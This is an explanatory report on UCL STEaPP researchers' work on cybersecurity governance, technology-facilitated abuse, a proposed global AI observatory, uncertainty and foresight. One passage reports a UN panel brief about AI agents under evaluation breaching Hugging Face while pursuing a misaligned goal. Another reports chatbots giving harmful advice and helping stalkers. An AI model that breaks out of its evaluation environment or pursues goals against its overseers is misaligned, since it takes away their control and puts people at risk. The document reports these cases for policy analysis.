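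The comparison has limits, some of which Carr and Lesniewska accept. The IPCC has not stopped governments from disagreeing about policy, and its critics say it neglects other sources of knowledge, such as indigenous peoples. Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle in cybersecurity than in climate science, because an intelligence agency may want to hide a software flaw so it can exploit it, whereas governments have much less to gain from hiding temperature records. Attackers also change their methods in response to defences, so a report that takes years to write could be out of date when it appears.

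### Comparing how states govern AI

Carr planned to use the social construction of technology to study AI during a six-month fellowship at the University of Technology Sydney, according to UTS's *Professor Global Politics & Cybersecurity at University College London to join HTI* (2023). She wanted to find out why countries such as the US, China and Australia govern AI differently, and what each hopes for and fears. The method focuses on what each government sees as the problem. A government that worries about falling behind its rivals will probably write different rules from one that worries about unfair decisions, even if companies in both countries sell the same system. Carr does not appear to have published findings from the comparison by December 2026.

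### Attackers who already have the password

Tanczer also uses the bicycle as an example of a technology first designed for men. She draws from it the practical lesson that designers overlook people unlike themselves, including people who live with an abuser.

Technology-facilitated abuse, or tech abuse, is the deliberate use of digital systems to coerce, harass, monitor or harm another person. It includes sending threats, installing spyware on someone's phone, sharing intimate images without consent and locking someone out of a bank account. The abuser may be a stranger or a colleague, but most of Tanczer's work concerns abuse by partners and former partners. In *Everyday tech can put victims of abuse further at risk*, Tanczer (2024) recalls that she came to the subject as a postdoctoral researcher at PETRAS and began to develop the idea in 2018.

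Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, a description of what they want to protect, who might attack it and how. In *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, Levy and Schneier (2020) cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security. The analyses covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat, but domestic abusers were almost entirely missing.

Suppose a couple have a video doorbell, a smart speaker and an app that controls the heating. He bought the devices and set them up, so he owns the account and she has a guest login. The account has a long, unique password, the software is up to date, and logging in from a new phone requires a code sent to his. A stranger would find it very hard to get in. Then the couple separate and he moves out. He can still open the app, see when she leaves and who visits, and turn off the heating at night. He can do all this without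 hacking anything because he still owns the account.

The code that would stop a stranger from taking over the account now also stops her. If she requests a new password, the email goes to him. If she calls the manufacturer, she has to persuade it to lock out its own customer. She could reset the devices and set them up in her own name, but that might erase the evidence, and losing access could provoke him. The devices could meet every requirement of Britain's product security law and still leave her in this position.

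Tanczer says that in heterosexual couples the man often buys the devices, sets them up and knows the passwords. She gives no figures, but the problem in the example depends only on one person controlling the account.

### The Gender and IoT project

Tanczer set up the Gender and IoT project at STEaPP with the digital rights charity Privacy International and a consortium of London organisations that work on violence against women. According to University College London, the project involved all 29 women's shelters and refuges in London. The partners produced guides and lists of resources for support workers.

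The team also studied how support services and professionals such as police officers understood tech abuse. The university reports that this abuse was increasing and that services struggled to advise people about connected devices. Their risk assessments and safety plans did not explicitly consider tech abuse, so a support worker following the standard questions might help a woman change her locks without asking who controlled the doorbell camera. The case study does not give the number of interviews, so it is better evidence that these gaps existed than of how common they were.

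Tanczer was also one of four researchers who studied what service providers working with victims in Australia and the UK thought of policing. The providers thought that police did not recognise tech abuse as part of coercive control and lacked the training and time to deal with it, according to a summary in the Mayor of London's *Tech-enabled violence against women and girls is a global emergency* (2026). Police officers might describe the problem differently.

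The Gender and IoT project had some clear effects on policy and practice. Tanczer trained staff at several charities and at a council's domestic abuse service. University College London reports in a case study that two parliamentary briefings cited five of her publications and that the National Cyber Security Centre developed guidance based on her work. The university wrote the case study to earn credit for this influence, so it had an incentive to present it favourably. None of these effects shows that victims became safer, which would be much harder to measure.

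### Measuring tech abuse

Tanczer now runs the Gender and Tech Research Lab in UCL's Department of Computer Science. Much of the lab's work is about measuring tech abuse. She points out that nearly everyone has a smartphone, so a survey that counted every abusive text message might find that all victims of domestic abuse had experienced tech abuse. A narrower definition would give a more useful number but exclude some real harm. In one study, her team asked experts around the world how to define tech abuse, and 67.2% did not know of any tool for measuring it.

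The lab's most detailed evidence comes from Refuge, a domestic abuse charity. Madeleine Janickyj and Tanczer analysed 1,525 referrals to its specialist tech abuse team between April 2019 and September 2023. Monitoring or controlling behaviour appeared in 49% of them and harassment in 31%. They also grouped victims with similar experiences. The Mayor of London reports that in the largest group, 54% of the abuse involved phones, calls or messages, and less than 4% involved security devices. About 92% of that group did not know what support they needed. The most effective help was often simple, such as securing an account.

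Judging by these figures, smart-home abuse, which drew Tanczer to the subject, is a small part of tech abuse. She agrees that most tech abuse involves cheap, familiar devices. Hidden monitoring may be undercounted because victims have to notice it before they can report it, but a policy aimed only at smart devices would miss most of the cases that Refuge sees. The sample covers only people who reached a specialist service, so it can't be used to estimate how common tech abuse is in the population.

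Other statistics in this debate measure different things. VISION's *What is tech abuse and how can we tackle it?*, a summary of the lab's 2025 policy briefing, puts the number of women in the UK who experienced domestic abuse in 2023–24 at 1.4 million, whether or not the abuse involved technology. The National Police Chiefs' Council counted at least 123,515 offences against women and girls with an online or technological element in the year to July 2023. This is closer to a count of tech abuse, but it leaves out abuse that victims did not report.

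The briefing recommends better coordination between police, charities and technology companies, with stable funding. It also calls for compulsory "abusability testing" of products. An abusability tester might start with a valid login and act as a former partner, rather than trying to break in as an ordinary security tester would. In the smart-home example, the tester would find within minutes that the woman could not remove the account owner. Regulators would find it difficult to decide what counts as a pass, because almost any device that shares information can help an abuser.

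In May 2026 the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, announced £6 million over three years to try new ways of supporting victims. He was speaking at a conference on tech abuse that UCL organised and his office supported, and said he was acting on UCL's research. The money was not announced as a grant to UCL.

### When protection becomes surveillance

Tanczer argues that the features abusers misuse are often ones customers want, such as location tracking and video recording. For example, a camera that lets a daughter check on her father with dementia also lets a husband watch his wife. Removing remote access would protect the wife, but the daughter could no longer use the camera to check on her father.

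Consent does not fully solve this. Levy and Schneier note that some people want a partner to see their location, for example when they walk home alone at night. But someone who agreed to this at the start of a relationship may be afraid to withdraw consent later. Small children and some people with dementia cannot give meaningful consent, and their carers have a duty to look after them. Motives can also be mixed, as when a man wants to know when to start dinner but is checking where his wife has been too.

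Monitoring a child secretly is harder to defend than doing so openly. Tanczer and two co-authors compared parental control apps from official app stores with apps that parents have to install from elsewhere. The unofficial apps had excessive access to personal data and could be hidden on the phone, so they were often little different from stalkerware, software for secretly spying on someone's phone. Requiring these apps to be visible would let parents keep monitoring openly while making secret surveillance harder. It would not help someone who knows about the monitoring but is too frightened to object.

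If a system notifies everyone in a household when settings change, a woman can find out that her partner has added a device, but he can also find out that she has removed one. Designers could let each adult leave a shared account without the owner's permission, or make it easy to transfer devices after a separation. Manufacturers would then need a way to handle disputes over who lives in a home, which an abuser could try to use to lock out a victim.

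Tanczer also warns against overstating what technology can do. Most of the frightening claims victims hear about smart devices are exaggerated, and not knowing what the devices can do adds to their fear. Good advice therefore has to rule out imaginary threats as well as identify real ones.

### Does the account extend to chatbots?

Researchers outside Tanczer's lab have begun to test AI systems as a source of that advice. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) put 193 questions, taken or adapted from online forums and earlier research, to four chatbots. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 were general-purpose models, while Ruth and Aimee were for people who had experienced partner violence. The researchers judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60% left out critical safety warnings.

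Some of the mistakes fit Tanczer's account well. In eight cases GPT-4 suggested a virtual private network (VPN) to someone worried about spyware on a phone. A VPN protects internet traffic from outsiders, but it doesn't stop spyware already on the phone from reading a message before it is sent. The researchers also surveyed 114 survivors. Some found the answers too long or hard to follow, and worried that the chatbots' advice did not account for the risk that an abuser might react violently.

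Current chatbots probably make fewer errors than the study found, because developers have since released much more capable models. Prakash and colleagues also assessed only single answers, whereas a real user could ask follow-up questions. But better technical knowledge will not enable a chatbot to detect whether an abuser reads the user's chat history. This matters in London, where the Suzy Lamplugh Trust, an anti-stalking charity, plans to include a chatbot in a new support service funded by the Mayor's office.

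Chatbots can also help abusers. The researchers flagged 54 of their 193 questions as possibly coming from abusers, such as one asking which spyware worked on a particular iPhone. That request is fairly easy to refuse, but a question about how spyware hides on a phone is harder because a victim may also need the answer.

*Invisible No More*, a 2026 report by Clare McGlynn and five co-authors, found that chatbots give stalkers detailed, personalised guidance and allow users to role-play rape and child sexual abuse with few safeguards, according to Durham University. A stalker who asks a chatbot for help fits Tanczer's definition of tech abuse, since one person is deliberately using a digital system against another. Role-play fits less well, because the user may not be trying to harm another person. McGlynn and her co-authors argue that the harm comes from companies' design choices, not only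 from users misusing the product. Their proposed remedies include changes to product safety law, which overlap with Tanczer's call for safer design. They report a severe lack of research on chatbots and violence against women, so it is too early to say how often these harms occur.

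## Institutions, uncertainty and foresight: Geoff Mulgan, Arthur Petersen, Ine Steenmans and Kevin Fong

Researchers know little about how often chatbots help abusers, and governments lack facts about many other uses of AI. Geoff Mulgan has proposed an international body to collect the missing facts. Salzburg Global's profile *Geoff Mulgan* describes him as a former head of the Strategy Unit and Policy Office under Tony Blair, and as chief executive of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, from 2011 to 2019. Since joining STEaPP in 2020, he has written a lot about organisations that governments need but lack.

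### A global observatory for AI

In July 2023 Mulgan, Malone and four colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. They observed that although AI is a field founded on data, people know very little about what is happening in it. Companies keep much of the important work secret. Governments, businesses and international organisations each collect some figures, but nobody puts them together. Mulgan and his colleagues argued that more serious regulation requires shared facts, because governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand.

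They gave the observatory six functions, including running a worldwide database of incidents. A standard report would cover what the AI system was for, what happened, and how the developer had trained and evaluated it. Their main example was biological risk, where AI might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In a longer essay for the magazine Noema, Mulgan and Siddarth added Rotterdam's problems with an algorithm for welfare payments. A database could reveal patterns that no single country would see. Suppose a lending model wrongly rejects applicants from poor districts in Brazil, and a bank in Poland has similar trouble with a model from the same supplier. Each bank might treat the problem as a local fault until someone compared the reports.

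The observatory would also keep a registry of the most important AI systems, chosen by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. Ideally it would set rules for giving outsiders access to the models. It would gather figures on spending, location and uses, and working groups would study the effects, including the benefits, on jobs, education, the media and healthcare. It would also offer governments policy options and model laws to adapt. Finally, it would publish an annual report with predictions and scenarios, mainly for technologies likely to come into use within two or three years.

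Like Carr and Lesniewska, Mulgan and his co-authors modelled their proposed observatory on the IPCC, which assesses climate research for governments. Scientists nominated by member organisations would do most of the work. But the observatory would have to work much faster than the IPCC. It would take contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens, and might reward whistleblowers who reported harmful or illegal conduct.

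Secrecy weakens the comparison with climate science here, as it does in cybersecurity, because the companies that build AI hold many of the most useful facts about it. Whistleblowers could reveal some of these facts, but a registry would need either the companies' consent or a law requiring them to take part. The proposal does not explain how the observatory would get either.

Mulgan and his co-authors wanted the observatory to concentrate on facts and leave prescription to governments. Their fifth function, providing model laws, fits poorly with that aim because a model law is a kind of advice about what the law should be. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version of the proposal by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, leaves out the model laws and keeps the database, the registry, the study of impacts and the annual report.

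### Observatories, regulators and testing institutes

An observatory collects and publishes information. A regulator may be able to fine a company or take its product off the market. A safety-testing institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examines AI systems, often before their release, to find out what they can do. Developers work with the British institute voluntarily and it has no statutory power, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

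If a company were about to release a model that might help people make a pathogen, a testing institute could ask it dangerous questions and measure how useful the answers were. A regulator with the right powers could then forbid the release. If the model came out anyway, an observatory could collect reports of misuse from many countries and publish what they had in common. It could not stop the misuse, but its data would help a regulator decide which rules to revise, and adaptive governance needs that kind of feedback. The observatory would also need to be careful what it published, because a detailed account of a biological incident could help someone repeat it.

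In the Noema essay, Mulgan predicted that the world would create many kinds of AI regulator, often with broad powers, and he did not expect the observatory to replace them. He pictured regulating AI as a cube, with harms along one side, fields such as health or policing along another, and possible responses along the third. For example, bias in policing might call for transparency about data, while the risk of disaster in war might call for a ban. There are hundreds of these combinations, so no single law or agency is likely to cover them all.

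### The UN's scientific panel

The closest thing to Mulgan's observatory is now the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN established on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They summarise existing research in an annual report that must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and they do not cover military AI. The panel does not set rules or enforce standards (The Next Web, 2026).

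The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva a few days later. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel only partly overlaps with the body Mulgan proposed, and there is no good evidence that his proposal led to it. Mulgan wrote that the idea of an IPCC for AI had already been around for several years.

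| Function in the 2023 proposal | The UN panel by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Incident database | Not in its mandate; has published a brief on one incident |
| Registry of major systems, with rules on access to models | Not in its mandate |
| Shared figures on spending, location and uses | Summarises existing research; no task of building a dataset |
| Working groups on AI's effects | May create working groups; first report covers seven areas |
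| Policy options and model laws | Reports must be non-prescriptive |
| Annual report with predictions and scenarios | Annual report; no required forecasting programme |

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), shows both the value of such a body and the gap that remains. It concerned a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating in the summer of 2026. According to the brief, three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel also concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

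The brief appeared on 21 September, within months of the breach. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, so Mulgan was right that a body for AI could work much faster. In exchange for this speed, the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The breach was also too prominent to miss, whereas an incident database would be most useful for small failures and near misses that never reach the news. The panel has no system for collecting them.

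### Can a global body work amid rivalry?

Critics can object that a new global body does not suit a time when the leading powers compete over AI and distrust the UN. Mulgan and his co-authors saw this difficulty and wrote that the observatory would have to convince the US, China, the UK, the EU and India. They also complained that the UN had already created many digital committees with grand titles and little effect.

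The UN panel's history supports part of the objection. The General Assembly established the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the US and Paraguay opposed the appointment of its members. The motion passed 117 to 2, according to the United Nations. The Inquirer quoted an American representative as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence.

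American opposition did not stop the global scientific panel from publishing its reports, but summarising published research requires little from any government. A registry of important systems would need information from American companies, which build many of the most capable models, and the US could tell them not to provide it. Governments may have agreed to the panel partly because it has so few powers. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that they could not agree on detailed principles for it and settled for a vague resolution.

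This suggests that different bodies could start different functions of the observatory. The UN can publish assessments now, while a smaller group of countries could start an incident database and require companies that sell in their markets to report to it. This would not depend on a global agreement, but it would leave gaps, especially in China and the US. It could also produce the "multiple unconnected efforts" that Mulgan and his co-authors feared, unless the countries used the same reporting form.

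### Scientific facts and political choices

Even a body that sticks to facts has to choose which facts matter. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the UN panel for defining AI in a way that leaves out the people who develop and train it. He argues that this definition, which the panel seems to have intended as neutral, obscures who is accountable. The observatory would face similar choices. For example, if it counted only malfunctions as incidents, it would miss a surveillance system that worked as its owner intended.

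Mulgan's book *When Science Meets Power* (2024) is about the relationship between scientific and political authority. He argues that science deals with what people know, while politics also deals with what they value. An epidemiologist may be able to estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, but cannot establish scientifically how many weeks of lost lessons that is worth. Mulgan thinks elected politicians have to make such decisions, including which risks scientists may take, but politicians often know too little about the science to make them well. He therefore wants institutions that combine scientific and political judgement, rather than rule by scientists.

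The observatory follows from this view, with scientists establishing the facts and governments deciding what to do. Salvaggio's criticism shows that these roles are harder to separate in practice. An observatory could reduce the problem by publishing its definitions and letting outsiders challenge them, but some disagreements about definitions would remain because they are really about policy.

### Designing new public institutions

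Mulgan has since argued more broadly that governments should redesign public bodies. In a February 2025 commentary, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Building the next generation of public institutions* (2025), he wrote that most of them are still organised as pyramids, as they were a century ago. He thought AI was the starkest example of the problem, because police forces, hospitals and lenders had used it for about 20 years but governments were only starting to create institutions to govern it. He partly blamed the industry for this delay, saying it had persuaded governments that AI was a fait accompli.

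In *Strength Without Weight*, Mulgan (2026) describes one alternative, a "mesh", which is a formal partnership between several levels of government, businesses and civil society. A written compact sets out what each partner must contribute, and the partners share data and hold one another to account. For example, a ministry, city councils, energy companies and charities might form a mesh to insulate homes. The ministry could pay, the councils could find the coldest homes, and all the partners could see which jobs were finished.

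Carr's objection to networks in cybersecurity also applies here, because each partner can blame another if the programme fails. A compact helps only if it names someone who is accountable for the result. Mulgan also wants governments to be simpler, and a partnership with a dozen members could easily be more complicated than the department it replaced.

Mulgan supports his designs mostly with examples, such as India's Aadhaar programme, which has given biometric identities to more than a billion people, and the Future Generations Commissioner in Wales. These cases show that governments can invent new kinds of institution, but because they are successes, they don't show how often similar designs fail. Mulgan is aware that research offers limited help, and in *Mobilising the academic study of organisations* he complains that different disciplines study the same institutions without noticing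 one another's work.

He co-founded the Institutional Architecture Lab (TIAL) to work on such designs. It has published a playbook for people creating or renewing institutions and a paper on redesigning government strategy teams, as APO's *The Institutional Architecture Lab* describes. In September 2026 Mulgan and his co-founder Juha Leppänen urged charitable foundations to support such work. They wrote in Philea's *The trouble with our institutions* (2026) that very little work had gone into designing institutions to govern AI while the technology spread. This claim is too strong, at least for international institutions, since *International AI Institutions* reviews a literature of proposed models and their critics. Mulgan and Leppänen also have an interest in such support, because their lab works with foundations.

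### Arthur Petersen on uncertainty

Scientists who advise governments also have to explain how far officials can trust their findings, which is Arthur Petersen's main subject. He trained in physics and philosophy, joined STEaPP full-time in September 2014 and has since been head of the department, according to Academia Europaea's *Arthur Petersen*.

Petersen's book *Simulating Nature* (2006, second edition 2012) classifies the uncertainties in computer simulations, especially those of the climate. He classifies them partly by location, since an error may come from the ideas behind a model, its equations, its input data, the computer code or the interpretation of the results. He also distinguishes uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to variability in nature. Scientists can express some uncertainties as a range with probabilities, but for others they can only describe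 what would happen under different assumptions. The classification also covers what modellers know they have left out, how reliable their methods are, and how their values affected their choices.

The way climate models handle clouds shows why this matters. A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes that are often around 100 kilometres wide. Many clouds are far smaller, so modellers use a simplified formula for their combined effect. Suppose they run a model 100 times with slightly different numbers in the formula, and every run gives between 2 and 4 degrees of warming. All 100 runs share the same formula, so if it omits an important process, the true answer could be outside that range, and more runs would not reveal the mistake. An official therefore needs a judgement about the quality of the method as well as the range.

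Other uncertainties in the same forecast need different treatment. Better cloud research could narrow the range, but it cannot predict how much carbon dioxide people will emit in 2060, because that depends on political decisions not yet made. Modellers handle this with scenarios. The weather in a particular year will also vary naturally, however good the model is.

The classification can change an official's decision about a dike, even though six kinds of uncertainty may be too much to absorb and don't determine how high the dike should be. If the range of sea-level rise is reliable, engineers can build for the top of it. If the method is doubtful, it may be better to build a dike that they can cheaply raise later.

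Petersen had practical reasons to think about such decisions, having spent more than 13 years advising the Dutch government on environment and infrastructure before joining UCL. He was chief scientist of PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, from 2011 to 2014. In 2010 he co-edited the agency's review of what the IPCC had written about the regional effects of climate change. The review followed the discovery of an error about how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. Since 2024 he has been chief scientific adviser to the Delta Commissioner, who oversees the country's programme for flood protection and fresh water, according to the Ian Ramsey Centre.

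### Ine Steenmans and the uses of foresight

When scientists cannot give reliable probabilities, officials can still compare how their options would perform in several possible futures. This is foresight, Ine Steenmans's field at STEaPP. One reason to use it, according to the UN panel, is that by the time the evidence about a new technology is clear, it may be too late to act.

A short exercise can be simple. Suppose a council has three weeks to decide where to rebuild a flooded school, and has poor data on both future floods and the number of children who will live nearby. Officials could combine those two unknowns into four futures, from many children and frequent floods to few children and rare floods, and check each plan against all four. A large new school on the old site might do well in only one, while a smaller building on higher ground, with room to extend, might be acceptable in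 all of them. The officials could also choose signs to watch for before paying for the extension, such as a rise in births.

The exercise does not show which future will happen, and it cannot replace basic facts, such as how many pupils the school has now, or settle whether taxpayers should pay more for safety. Three weeks is also little time to find people who think differently from the officials, so the four futures may leave out the one that matters. Foresight is hard to evaluate because a scenario, unlike a forecast, contains no prediction to check once the date arrives. The best test is whether the exercise changed the decision for a good reason.

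### Kevin Fong's evidence to Parliament

Kevin Fong, a consultant anaesthetist, holds STEaPP's chair in public engagement and innovation and co-presents *The Artificial Human*, a BBC radio programme and podcast about AI. On 29 October 2025 he gave evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. He drew on his medical work and on interviews for the programme, so his evidence is better at showing how AI can harm people than how often it does.

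According to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Fong thought AI differed from earlier technologies mainly because it could convincingly pass as a person, whether or not it was conscious. He described a chatbot that an American eating disorders charity had offered to patients. It advised them to restrict calories and measure body fat with callipers, which could make their illness worse.

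He also discussed who is responsible when medical AI makes a mistake. ECG machines have suggested diagnoses since he qualified in 1998, but doctors have remained responsible because they learn how the machines work and where they fail. Fong thought newer AI required a new framework, since doctors cannot find out how some algorithms reach their answers. But anaesthetists already use drugs whose mechanisms scientists do not fully understand, relying on trials, monitoring and a regulator that can withdraw a drug. AI could be handled in a similar way, provided someone keeps testing it after each change.

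Fong wanted specific rules for AI in medicine and cited thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, as a reason for regulating medical technology firmly. He was less sure how to regulate AI elsewhere. As a compromise he suggested regulatory sandboxes, which the MHRA was already using for medical AI, but he had no proposal for how to set them up.

Fong said that people who are harmed often have little recourse. A Norwegian man, for example, found that a language model had falsely described him as the murderer of two of his children, and he got little response when he complained to the company. Fong asked how governments could give regulators the "teeth" to obtain redress for such people. He also told the committee that technology is neutral and that what matters is how people deploy it. Baroness Kennedy compared this to an argument of the American gun lobby. Her objection has some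 force, because companies make design choices, such as making a chatbot sound human, before anyone uses the product.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its own recommendations in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. It called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new independent regulator, and gave the government two months to respond. The committee wants Parliament to ban some uses of AI, require prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights, and place fewer duties on low-risk systems. Companies would have duties at every stage, from designing a model to using it, because the committee thought developers could too easily pass liability to their customers. The committee also wants organisations to tell people when AI significantly affects them, and wants stronger protection against the misuse of automated decisions. The regulator would set codes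 of practice, monitor harms and punish companies that broke the rules.

Some of this matches Fong's concerns, particularly about opacity and redress. But the committee held ten sessions of oral evidence and received more than 70 written submissions, and none of its recommendations can be traced to him alone. It also recommended a central regulator with the power to impose sanctions, whereas Fong left open what form regulation should take outside medicine.
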